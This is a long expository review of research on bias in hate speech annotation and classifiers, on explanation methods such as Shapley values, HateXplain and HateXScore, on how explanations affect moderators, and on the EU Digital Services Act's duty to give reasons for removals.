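People in the same group can also judge a comment differently because of their beliefs. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE, and five contained swear words but attacked nobody. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs. The table shows correlations between those answers and the ratings.

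| Annotator's belief | Anti-Black posts rated racist | AAE posts rated racist | Posts with swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | Not significant |
| Hate speech is harmful | 0.53 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | Not significant | 0.25 |

Squaring the correlations shows that racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, but less than 1% of the variation for the AAE posts. Both results appear together in the paper's summary, although the second is tiny.

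Even the first result comes partly from measuring the same opinion twice. The scale for racist beliefs covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and in one of the anti-Black posts, the writer asks why there is no white history month. Someone who shares that resentment is unlikely to call the post racist.

Participants' race affected their ratings less than their beliefs did. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts or how offensive they found the posts in African American English (AAE). A company that recruited annotators of different races but ignored their beliefs could still get very different labels from one panel to the next.

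In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, six per post, which is closer to how researchers usually collect labels. People with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, especially posts with a reclaimed slur against Black people.

In what they call a pilot study, Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with Perspective's toxicity scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The researchers infer that Perspective, like the first group, underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts. The evidence is thin, because both correlations are weak and the difference between them just misses statistical significance. A correlation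 also shows only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not whether one is too low.

### Warmth, competence and hate speech labels

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of whether stereotypes pass from people into labels and from labels into software. They used the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology that says people judge a group mainly by its warmth (whether its members mean well) and its competence (whether they can act on their intentions).

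An earlier version of the paper, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), gives examples of how Americans stereotype various groups.

| | Seen as competent | Seen as incompetent |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen as warm** | Christians, heterosexual people | Elderly people, disabled people |
| **Seen as cold** | Rich people, Asian people | Homeless people, Arabs |

#### 857 untrained annotators

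In the first study, 857 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans, rated a typical member of each of eight groups: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, Black people and gay people. They rated friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence on an eight-point scale. The researchers averaged the first three ratings into a warmth score and used intelligence as the measure of competence. Participants then read seven posts about each group from the social network Gab and decided which were hate speech. The researchers had chosen posts on which trained annotators disagreed.

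People labelled more posts as hateful when they considered the group more competent. Each extra point on the competence scale went with 3% more hate labels, so going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about 23%. With only seven posts per group, that is at most one or two extra labels. How warm people considered the group made no significant difference.

Participants also disagreed with one another more about posts on groups they considered less competent. The paper reports that a one-point drop in perceived competence raised the odds of disagreement by 25.2%, but that is how much the odds fall when competence rises by a point. The coefficient of −0.29 implies that a one-point drop raises the odds by 34%, since e⁰·²⁹ is 1.34. The paper's formula for disagreement also counts the people who agreed with a participant. This is probably a misprint, but if the researchers calculated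 disagreement that way, the finding would be reversed.

Davani and colleagues suggest that untrained annotators protect groups they respect and tend to ignore attacks on other groups. The study shows only a correlation between respecting groups and recognising hate speech. For example, people with more education might both rate other groups as more intelligent and recognise more hate speech.

#### 27,665 posts and 18 trained annotators

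The second study used the Gab Hate Corpus, the source of those posts. The corpus has 27,665 posts. At least three of 18 trained research assistants judged each post, giving 91,967 labels in total, and the majority vote became the final label.

The researchers had not asked these annotators about their stereotypes. Instead, they used word vectors that a program had derived from the way words occur together in Wikipedia. They compared the vector for each group's name with the vectors of 192 words associated with competence:

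competence of a group = (1/192) × Σ cos(vector of the group's name, vector of a competence word)

The cosine is close to 1 if two vectors point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers calculated warmth the same way from 184 other words. "Man" had the highest competence score, at 0.22, and "elder" had the highest warmth score, at 0.19.

Trained annotators agreed more about posts that mentioned groups with high warmth or competence scores. But they were less likely to label a post as hateful if the group scored high on competence, whereas untrained annotators were more likely to. For trained annotators, the odds of a hate label were about a quarter lower for a group whose competence score was one standard deviation (0.04) higher.

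Davani and colleagues offer two explanations for the change of direction. One is that the trained annotators were different people with different preparation. They were psychology undergraduates who had studied a manual on hateful rhetoric and passed a test of about 30 messages. Most were liberal, and their training emphasised the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups, so they may have been especially alert to attacks on those groups.

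The other explanation is that the posts were different. The first study had seven posts about each group, all of them hard to judge. The full corpus includes whatever people wrote on Gab, where groups that people stereotype as incompetent may attract more hate. In that case the trained annotators could have labelled every post correctly and still produced the pattern.

The first study compares people with different opinions of a group, while the second compares different groups without considering any individual annotator's opinion. Both results can therefore be true, and the second does not show that training reverses an annotator's bias.

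#### 100 training runs

In the third study, the researchers trained three types of classifier on the Gab Hate Corpus: BERT, RoBERTa and an older type based on word counts. They trained each type 100 times on a random 80% of the posts and tested it on the other 20%. They checked whether errors were more common for groups with low warmth or competence scores.

All three types made more false positives on posts about groups with lower scores. For BERT, a one-point rise in competence went with 20.3% fewer false positives, and a one-point rise in warmth with 8.4% fewer. The size of these effects is hard to judge because the paper does not define a "point" here. The original competence scores range only from −0.03 to 0.22, so the researchers probably rescaled them.

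The results for false negatives were inconsistent. BERT and the word-count classifier missed more hate speech about groups with low competence scores, but RoBERTa missed slightly less.

According to the paper, the researchers calculated each group's false positive ratio by dividing its false positives by all posts that mention the group. An ordinary false positive rate would divide them by the acceptable posts only. Suppose 100 posts mention each of two groups, and 90 posts about the first and 40 about the second are acceptable. A classifier that wrongly flags half of the acceptable posts about each group has the same ordinary false positive rate for both, but its ratios under the study's method are 0.45 and 0.20.

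This definition probably makes the main finding look weaker than it is. Groups with low competence scores had more hateful posts, and therefore fewer acceptable ones that the classifier could wrongly flag, but they still had higher false positive ratios. The definition has the opposite effect on false negatives. When a group has more hateful posts, there are more for a classifier to miss, so the ratio can rise even if the classifier misses the same share of attacks on every group. That could explain the results for BERT and the word-count classifier.

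### Did the classifiers learn stereotypes?

Davani and colleagues conclude that classifiers trained on human labels acquire biases against marginalised groups. Their results are consistent with this but do not establish that annotators' stereotypes cause the errors. If people on Gab attack a group often, a classifier can develop identity-term bias even if every label is correct. The groups people see as cold and incompetent may also be the ones they attack most, which would produce the same correlation between stereotypes and errors.

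The researchers checked whether the number of posts about a group explained the trained annotators' labels, and the association with competence remained. But this problem would come from the share of those posts that are hateful, rather than the number of posts.

The word vectors may not measure stereotypes well either. Across the eight groups in both the survey and the vector analysis, the correlation between survey and vector scores was −0.07 for competence and 0.09 for warmth. Survey participants rated Jewish people the most intelligent of the eight groups, but the vectors placed them slightly below the average for competence. Eight groups are too few for a precise correlation, but these results provide no evidence that the survey and the vectors measure the same beliefs. The findings about untrained annotators and those about classifiers are therefore separate pieces of evidence.

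The 100 runs of each classifier produced 553,300 predictions but far fewer independent observations, because each post was in the test set about 20 times. "Non-binary" appeared in only 13 predictions, which probably all concerned a single post, while "white" appeared in 16,155, or roughly 800 posts. Repeating the training shows how much the results vary with the training sample, but it adds no new posts or groups. The comparison depends on about 60 group names, so its very small p-values overstate the certainty.

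The classifiers were also weak. BERT had an average F1 of 48 out of 100, RoBERTa did about as well, and the word-count classifier scored 35. A more accurate classifier might rely less on group names, so the pattern may not appear in the systems platforms use now.

A better test would be to have people with different stereotypes label the same posts, then train a separate classifier on each group's labels. Goyal and colleagues did this with annotators grouped by identity, but not by the stereotypes they hold.

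In *Socially Responsible Hate Speech Detection*, Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) ran a word-swap test on 300 stereotyping sentences in English and Portuguese. One classifier labelled "Gay men care more about fashion than anything else" as hate speech, but not the same sentence about straight men. The researchers count this as evidence that the classifier reflects a stereotype. However, only the sentence about gay men repeats a common stereotype, so a site that bans stereotypes could reasonably treat the two differently. The test is more convincing when both versions deserve the same label, as when two sentences about a woman who was afraid to call the police differ only in her immigration status.

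### Prejudice in the word vectors

Software can also pick up associations before anyone labels a comment. Transformers learn from large amounts of ordinary text before developers train them to detect hate speech, and that text contains insults. In *Thesis Distillation*, Elsafoury (2023) defines systematic offensive stereotyping as a consistent association in word vectors between swear words and marginalised groups. For example, if people often write a group's name next to slurs, the vector for the name may move closer to the vectors for the slurs.

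An association between a group's name and swear words differs from the stereotypes in the warmth and competence model, which are beliefs about what a group is like. The name could be close to swear words because people insult the group, even if the insults have nothing to do with intelligence or friendliness. Changing the annotators would not remove the association, because it exists before they start work.

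In *SOS*, Elsafoury, Wilson and colleagues (2022) found the association in almost all the sets of word vectors they examined. Its strength corresponded to survey results on online extremism, which suggests that the vectors reflect abuse people experience. But they found no evidence that the association explained how well hate speech detectors performed.

A later study of three language models, *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models* (Elsafoury, 2023), found the association in all of them. It reports that the association affects how fairly the models detect hate speech, but found no strong evidence that it affects their overall performance. Both can be true if errors shift from one group to another while the total stays about the same. Existing methods for removing bias weakened the association for some groups and strengthened it for others.

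### Language models with political personas

An LLM's judgements can also depend on the role that its prompt gives it. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models each answer a political questionnaire in the role of 200,000 invented personas. For each model, they selected 400 personas with extreme positions, and the model then judged the same texts or memes in each of these roles.

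On 10,000 texts, the personas hardly changed accuracy. Qwen2.5 32B was right 80.8% of the time without a persona and an average of 81.3% of the time with one. But Llama 3.1 70B flagged 36.7% of the texts when given a left-wing libertarian persona and 31.5% when given a right-wing authoritarian one. The left-wing persona caught more hate speech but also flagged more harmless texts, so the two personas were almost equally accurate.

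The differences were larger for 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. Annotators had labelled all these posts hateful, so a higher percentage in the table means the model missed fewer attacks.

| Group under attack | Flagged by Llama 3.1 70B with left-wing personas | Flagged with right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
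| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

When given a political persona, the model was more likely to flag attacks on that persona's side. Qwen2.5 32B showed the same pattern, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B flagged more posts of every kind when given left-wing personas.

Civelli and colleagues chose extreme personas to make any effect easier to see, and a model may exaggerate the role it is given. A site is unlikely to tell its moderation software to act like a political extremist. The experiment shows that a prompt can change which groups the software protects without changing its accuracy much, but it doesn't show that ordinary prompts do this.

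### Uncertainty across annotator groups

Researchers can also test whether a model's confidence fits some annotators' labels better than others'. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) did this with eight hate speech classifiers and three LLMs. They used the *Social Bias Frames* posts and CREHate, two datasets that record annotators' gender and ethnicity. CREHate has 1,580 posts with about 27 labels each.

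The researchers measured the distance between the model's probabilities and an annotator's label, then subtracted the distance between those probabilities and the majority label. Each distance is a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the label. If a model gives a post a 60% probability of being hateful, its Brier score is 0.16 for an annotator who says "hateful" and 0.36 for a majority that says "acceptable". The result is −0.20, which is negative because the model is closer to the dissenting annotator. The researchers then compared the distribution of these results for each group of annotators with the distribution for all annotators.

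They report that most models were least certain about labels from non-white annotators. That fits the *Social Bias Frames* data, but in CREHate, for 10 of the 11 models, the distribution for non-white men was the closest to the overall distribution. The differences are also very small. The largest divergence was 0.01, about the same as the divergence between a 50–50 split and a 57–43 split.

Another weakness of the measure is that it is zero whenever an annotator agrees with the majority, whatever the model predicts. A group that disagrees with the majority more often can therefore stand out even if the model treats everyone's labels alike. This may be why the divergence for non-white women in CREHate was almost the same for ten of the 11 models, although the models differ greatly in design.

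## Whether a system can explain a flag

A classifier may have learned a prejudice from its labels, or may react to the name of a group, and its score doesn't show whether either has happened. If the system explained why it flagged a comment, moderators could catch some of these mistakes, and the comment's author could dispute the decision.

### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose a system wrongly flags "The leaked email says 'migrants are vermin'." It could attach any of these explanations:

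- the rule it applied: "Hate speech: comparing people to animals"
- the words that raised the score: "vermin" and "migrants"
- a written reason: "The comment dehumanises migrants by comparing them to vermin."

The rule identifies the accusation but gives no evidence for it. The list of words is more useful for finding the mistake, because a moderator can see that "the leaked email says" made little difference. The written reason is the easiest to read, but it attributes the insult to the commenter, and a moderator in a hurry might accept it.

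The rule given for a flag is usually just the name of the category that scored above the threshold. A separate calculation identifies the words that contributed to the flag, and an LLM writes the reason, sometimes after a different program has decided to flag the comment.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the system reached its decision.

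A classifier might give "My gay neighbours are disgusting" a score of 0.90, but 0.86 without "disgusting" and 0.15 without "gay". An explanation that highlights "disgusting" is plausible, since most people would choose that word, but it is unfaithful because the word hardly affected the score. An explanation that highlights "gay" looks absurd but is faithful, and it alerts the developers to identity-term bias. Choosing the explanation that looks more sensible would hide this fault.

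### Measuring what each word contributes

The simplest way to find the important words is to delete them one at a time:

contribution = score of the whole comment − score without the word

This can go wrong when two words have the same effect. Suppose a classifier gives these scores to the comment "Filthy, disgusting migrants" and to its parts.

| Words left in the comment | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
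| "migrants" | 0.20 |
| "filthy" | 0.65 |
| "disgusting" | 0.65 |
| "filthy", "disgusting" | 0.75 |
| "filthy", "migrants" | 0.90 |
| "disgusting", "migrants" | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.95 |

Deleting either "filthy" or "disgusting" lowers the score by only 0.05, because the other insult is still there. Deleting "migrants" lowers it by 0.20, so by this measure the name of the group matters four times as much as either insult.

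Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players, avoid this problem. The program starts with an empty comment, adds the words one by one and records how much each word changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order and takes the average:

Shapley value of a word = (1/n!) × Σ (score after adding the word − score before)

Here *n* is the number of words, and *n*! is the number of orders. Three words have six orders.

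| Order of adding the words | "filthy" | "disgusting" | "migrants" |
|---|---|---|---|
| filthy, disgusting, migrants | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| filthy, migrants, disgusting | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| disgusting, filthy, migrants | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| disgusting, migrants, filthy | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| migrants, filthy, disgusting | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| migrants, disgusting, filthy | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
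| **Average** | **0.35** | **0.35** | **0.20** |

The insults now count for more than the group's name. The three values add up to 0.90, which is exactly the difference between the scores of the whole comment and an empty one.

A value of 0.20 for "migrants" does not prove that the classifier is biased. The word on its own raises the score from 0.05 to 0.20, which may indicate bias. But it also raises the score of a comment that already contains an insult, and this is appropriate because "filthy, disgusting" could describe a kitchen rather than people. A person must still decide which part of the word's influence is legitimate.

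The calculation needs a score for every combination of words. A comment of 20 words has more than a million combinations, so programs score only a sample of them. Many of the shortened comments are also ungrammatical, and a classifier's score for a fragment such as "email says are" may be a poor guide to how it handles real sentences.

### Words that people marked

Mathew and colleagues wanted to know whether classifiers rely on the words that people would point to. They collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, and three crowdworkers labelled each one hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them called a post hateful or offensive, two or three people then marked the words that justified the label, known as the post's rationale. People marked five or six words on average, and the average post had 23.

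The researchers measured plausibility by how well the words a model relied on matched the ones people had marked. For faithfulness they took the five words with the most influence on the model and made two comparisons:

comprehensiveness = score of the whole post − score without the five words

sufficiency = score of the whole post − score of the five words alone

If the five words produced the decision, removing them should lower the score sharply, so comprehensiveness should be high. The words alone should produce nearly the same score as the full comment, so sufficiency should be low.

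Some models learned only from the labels, while others also learned to focus on the marked words. The table compares BERT with a BiRNN, an older kind of neural network that processes a text word by word in both directions. The five words are those with the highest attention weights, the numbers that set how much a model draws on each word.

| Model | Trained on marked words? | Accuracy | Match with people's marks (F1) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
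|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | No | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| BiRNN | Yes | 62.9% | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| BERT | No | 69.0% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| BERT | Yes | 69.8% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

The extra training made the BiRNN's explanations more plausible but no more faithful. It made BERT's explanations worse on all three measures, although BERT became slightly more accurate. The result depends on how the researchers chose the five words. When they used LIME, which deletes random sets of words and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores, the extra training raised BERT's comprehensiveness from 0.44 to 0.50.

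Training on the marked words can reduce bias even if it doesn't lead to better explanations. It raised BERT's combined subgroup AUC for ten targeted groups from 0.76 to 0.81, so the model became better at separating harmful posts about a group from harmless ones.

If a label is wrong, the marks that justify it are unreliable too. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a newer model whose output differed from the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two reviewers found problems with 335 of these labels, such as "normal" for posts that insulted a group. They did not review the other posts, so the number of bad labels among those is unknown.

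#### Training models to explain themselves

Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, return to the idea with newer classifiers. During training, their program penalises a classifier both for wrong answers and for relying on words other than those people marked:

total error = classification error + λ × mismatch with people's marks

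A larger λ puts more weight on matching the marks. The researchers used HateXplain and about 6,500 Hinglish posts, and trained a separate model for each of four ways of measuring a word's influence. Two of the methods calculate how sensitive the score is to small changes in a word's vector. One, integrated gradients, adds up this sensitivity as the vector grows from zero to its normal value.

| Method | Match with marks, English | Fall in score without the words, English | Match with marks, Hinglish | Fall in score without the words, Hinglish |
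|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

On real data, attention gave the most plausible explanations in English and LIME did so in Hinglish, but integrated gradients gave the most faithful ones in both. A developer who chose a method by how well it matched people's marks would not have chosen the one that best showed what the classifier relied on.

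The size of the fall also depends on how many words the researchers removed. With integrated gradients, the fall for Hinglish was 0.82 when they removed every word scoring above a cut-off, but 0.41 when they removed a fixed number of the top-scoring words. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that their training improves explanations, but they report no explanation scores for a model without it, so the results cannot confirm this. Accuracy rose by at most two percentage points.

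### Reasons written by language models

An LLM can write a fluent reason for any verdict, right or wrong. If it gives the verdict first, the reason cannot have caused it. If it writes out its reasoning first, that text can influence the verdict, but the model may already have favored one answer. In the audit of reclaimed slurs, models repeated the definitions from their instructions whichever verdict they reached.

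Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, propose an automatic test of written reasons. It averages four scores between 0 and 1:

HateXScore = (conclusion + quotation + group + consistency) / 4

The first score is 1 if the reason gives a clear verdict on whether the text is hateful. The group score is 1 if the reason mentions a protected group from a chosen list, by default one from the United Nations. The consistency score is 1 if the verdict fits the quotation and group scores.

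The quotation score tests faithfulness. The program hides the words of the comment that are quoted in the reason, then runs the model again. If the model first classified the comment as hateful, the score is the change in the probability of hate. If it first classified the comment as harmless, hiding the quoted words should change little, so the score is 1 minus the change. The score is 0 if the quotation is empty or covers the entire comment.

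Hu and Lee tested seven LLMs on six datasets in English, Chinese and Korean. These are the results for HateCheck.

| Model | Accuracy | Quotation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 92.7% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.3% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 27B | 85.1% | 0.33 |
| Gemma 9B | 83.8% | 0.55 |
| Qwen 7B | 83.2% | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2B | 70.4% | 0.10 |

Mistral and Qwen were about equally accurate, but Qwen's quotations were much more closely tied to its verdicts. A moderator who checked only Mistral's accuracy would have had no reason to distrust its explanations. Size did not guarantee faithfulness either, since Gemma 27B did worse than Gemma 9B. All seven models are at least two years old, and today's best models may do better.

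A good explanation can fail the test. If a model quotes only "filthy" from "Filthy, disgusting migrants", hiding the word hardly changes the verdict because the other insult remains. The test also checks only whether the quoted words affect the verdict, not whether the argument about them does, so a model could pass by quoting the right phrase even if it gives a false account of why the phrase is hateful.

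The printed formula also scores the two verdicts unequally. For a "not hateful" verdict, the consistency score is 1 only if the quotation score is below 0.3 and the reason names no group. Such a verdict can therefore score at most 0.75 in total, while a "hateful" verdict can reach 1. This may be a misprint, but if the researchers used the formula as printed, their averages favour models that call more comments hateful.

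Three annotators checked 600 of GPT-4o's explanations, and their judgements agreed well with the quotation and group scores. But people cannot observe what influenced a model, so the annotators could judge only plausibility, meaning whether a quotation looked decisive. When a model's classification differed from a dataset's label, the annotators sided with the model in 75% of cases with a HateXScore above 0.5 and in 23% of the others. Hu and Lee see this as a way to find bad labels, and it probably does find some, since one dataset had labelled "hate white people" as not hateful. However, the annotators read the explanations before choosing, so a well-written one may have persuaded them.

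#### MoMoE's explanations

In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) send each Reddit comment to several small language models, each trained on a different community or type of rule-breaking. The system combines the models' votes and records them in a log. GPT-4o then turns the log into a short explanation for moderators, so the models don't have to explain their own votes.

In one example, the explanation recommends human review because the models disagreed, and names the "Civility and Respect" model as the one with the most weight. It also lists two suspicious phrases, "go back to your country" and "lmao".

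The researchers read 120 explanations, four from each of 30 communities, and reported that all matched the log. A sample of that size cannot rule out occasional mistakes. If one explanation in 40 were wrong, the researchers would still have about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes in 120.

The larger problem is that the log records how each model voted and with what confidence, but not why. GPT-4o, which did not vote, picked the suspicious phrases from the comment, and the researchers did not test whether removing them would change the votes. The explanation therefore reports the vote accurately, which helps a moderator see when the models disagree, but its account of the comment is only a guess. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues did not test the explanations on moderators.

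### Do explanations help moderators?

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with coloured tags on the important phrases. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

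The rule made no difference to the moderators' speed, perhaps because they already knew the policy. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at the rule only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored it. With the tags, they were 1.34 seconds (7.4%) faster per post and no less accurate. Over 800 posts, that would save about 18 minutes in four hours of work. Nine moderators became significantly faster, three became slower and the rest did not change. All three who slowed down had seen the tagged posts first, when they were still getting used to the task.

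People, not software, produced these tags. The researchers deliberately made some of them wrong, but 80% of the posts were hateful and had correct tags. The best available system for producing such tags had an F1 score of only 53%, so moderators using it would have seen far more mistakes.

*BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested written explanations that name the targeted group and the implied stereotype, based on *Social Bias Frames*. 454 crowdworkers judged 30 posts: ten easy ones, ten with subtle prejudice, and ten that looked toxic but were harmless. Some participants read explanations written by the researchers, others read explanations written by GPT-3.5, and the rest saw only the name of the group or nothing.

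The researchers' explanations raised people's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly prejudiced posts and by 7.7 points on the posts that only looked toxic. The paper reports that GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the subtly prejudiced posts, but its figures are inconsistent. Those gains imply a difference of 4.8 points between the two groups on these posts, but the paper gives their accuracy as 64.1% with the researchers' explanations and 56.4% with GPT-3.5's, a difference of 7.7 points. If the figures for the researchers' explanations are right, people with no explanation were right 56.9% of the time, and GPT-3.5's explanations did not help.

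GPT-3.5 correctly explained only six of the ten subtly prejudiced posts. When it wrongly described one prejudiced post as harmless, the share of people who judged that post correctly fell from 55.4% to 39.8%. When it correctly identified a stereotype about transgender people in another post, the share rose by about 20 percentage points. So people tended to follow the explanation whether it was right or wrong.

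Explanations slowed Zhang and colleagues' participants, raising the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15. The researchers consider this delay partly justified when the stakes are high, but hope that later studies will find ways to reduce it. The Snapchat moderators became faster because the tags added only a short legend to read and most moderators already knew what to look for. A site might therefore use tags for routine abuse and keep written explanations for subtle cases, but neither experiment tested that combination.

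#### Persuasive reasons for the wrong verdict

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested how far a bad explanation can mislead people. They took 100 tweets from HateXplain and had GPT-3 explain both why each one was hateful and why it was not. They recruited 2,400 people to rate the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful).

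| What people saw | Average rating of non-hateful tweets | Average rating of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Reason why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Reason why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both reasons | 3.14 | 3.97 |

GPT-3's reasons for calling a tweet hateful or not hateful could move people's opinions in either direction. Reasons for calling a hateful tweet hateful had no such effect, probably because most people already agreed. Showing people the reasons for both sides cancelled the effect on average opinion, but two sets of reasons take longer to read. When the researchers asked GPT-3 for step-by-step reasoning on both sides, the text averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 people did not scroll to the end.

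Wang and colleagues estimate that the explanations caused people to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets, but this is probably too high. They counted a tweet as misjudged if the majority judgment of three people who saw an explanation differed from that of three others who had not. Two groups of three would disagree about some tweets even without explanations, and the study did not measure how often. The changes in the average ratings are better evidence.

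The researchers told GPT-3 which side to argue. A moderation site would not normally do this, but an LLM asked to justify its own wrong verdict is doing much the same task.

### Putting the stereotype into words

To explain why a subtle comment is prejudiced, a system has to state the prejudice. For "Funny how clean the street got once those families moved out", it might write that the comment implies a certain ethnic group is dirty. The comment doesn't make this claim explicitly or name a group, so the moderator reads a cruder statement than the one the author posted.

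The author may also have been reporting only that the families left their rubbish on the pavement, in which case the system has invented both the stereotype and its target. It may name that group because its training data often link the group with dirt, and the explanation then presents the model's association as the author's opinion.

Wang and colleagues describe a real tweet saying that Twitter should ban Nazis before worrying about its author's own tweets. When asked why this was hateful, GPT-3 wrote that it "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology", although the tweet calls for a ban on Nazis. Two of the three people who saw the tweet alone rated it as not hateful, but two of the three who also read GPT-3's explanation rated it as hateful.

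A test such as HateXScore can give a high score to an explanation that misreads the post. In one of Hu and Lee's examples, a post uses the phrase "white trash" and calls the Ku Klux Klan despicable. The dataset labels the post not hateful, presumably because its target is the Klan. A model's explanation treated the post as an attack on white people in general, yet it got the maximum score of 1 because it quoted a phrase that influenced the model's decision and named a protected group.

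Leaving the stereotype out of the explanation also has drawbacks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the name of the group took about 15 seconds per post but did not become more accurate. Of these people, 56% found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who read a full explanation. Tags work well for an open insult, but a comment that only hints at a prejudice may contain no phrase to tag.

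A system could reduce the risk by marking its statement as one possible reading and naming a group only if the comment does. For the comment about the street, it could write: "This may imply that the families were dirty. The comment does not say who they were." A moderator would then know what to check in the rest of the thread.

Mathew and colleagues cite research suggesting that repeated exposure to hate speech can increase prejudice. It is unknown whether reading hundreds of written-out stereotypes has the same effect. More than three-quarters of the people who read Zhang and colleagues' explanations said the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone had come to believe the stereotypes.

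### Telling people why their post disappeared

People whose posts are removed often receive no explanation. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Reddit did not notify users of removals automatically, and most communities chose not to tell them. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason. People who had received an explanation or read the community's rules were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

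Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that people who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of later removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, summarises a newer study of about 10,000 Reddit users, which found that users broke fewer rules after a removal, especially if they had received an explanation or guidelines.

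Explanations may also affect people other than the user whose post was removed. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) studied two large Reddit communities and found that people who saw explanations for the removal of other users' posts posted more afterwards.

The content of the message matters too. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a thread on the forum of the discussion software Discourse, one participant complained that a notice calling a post "inappropriate" was too vague. An author could reply that the post was fine. A notice that names only the rule has this weakness, particularly if the rule is broad.

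However, longer messages are not always better. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. Moderators were more likely to have to act against the same user again after long explanations. This link was almost five times as strong when the removed content was harmful or illegal as when the problem concerned the user's account. Users repeated violations less often after messages that used the language of cause and effect, and they complied slightly better after messages from bots than after messages from people.

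These are correlations, and moderators may write longer messages to people they already expect to cause trouble. The data also cover only removals that came with a message, so they cannot show whether a long explanation is worse than none. The earlier Reddit studies have a similar weakness, since moderators may explain themselves mainly to people who seem sincere.

None of these studies tested whether the explanations matched the software's actual reasons for flagging comments. If software removes a comment that quotes an insult to condemn it, and sends the author a message citing the rule against hate speech, the author may stop quoting insults or stop opposing them. Either way, the author will have fewer comments removed, and a study that counts removals will record the message as a success.

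### The duty to give reasons in the EU

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts content as illegal or against its terms. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, restrictions include removing a comment, blocking access to it and demoting it. A platform must therefore give the comment's author a reason even if it only makes the comment less visible.

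Under *Article 17*, the platform must cite the law or term it relied on and explain why the content breaches it. It must also disclose whether it used automated means to detect the content or make the decision, and tell the author how to appeal.

A notice that just names the hate speech rule meets only part of this duty. GFF, a German civil-rights organisation, argues in a complaint about YouTube that the reason must fit the specific case and identify the disputed part of the content. It points out that the law also requires the notice to give the facts and circumstances behind the decision, in enough detail for the user to challenge it.

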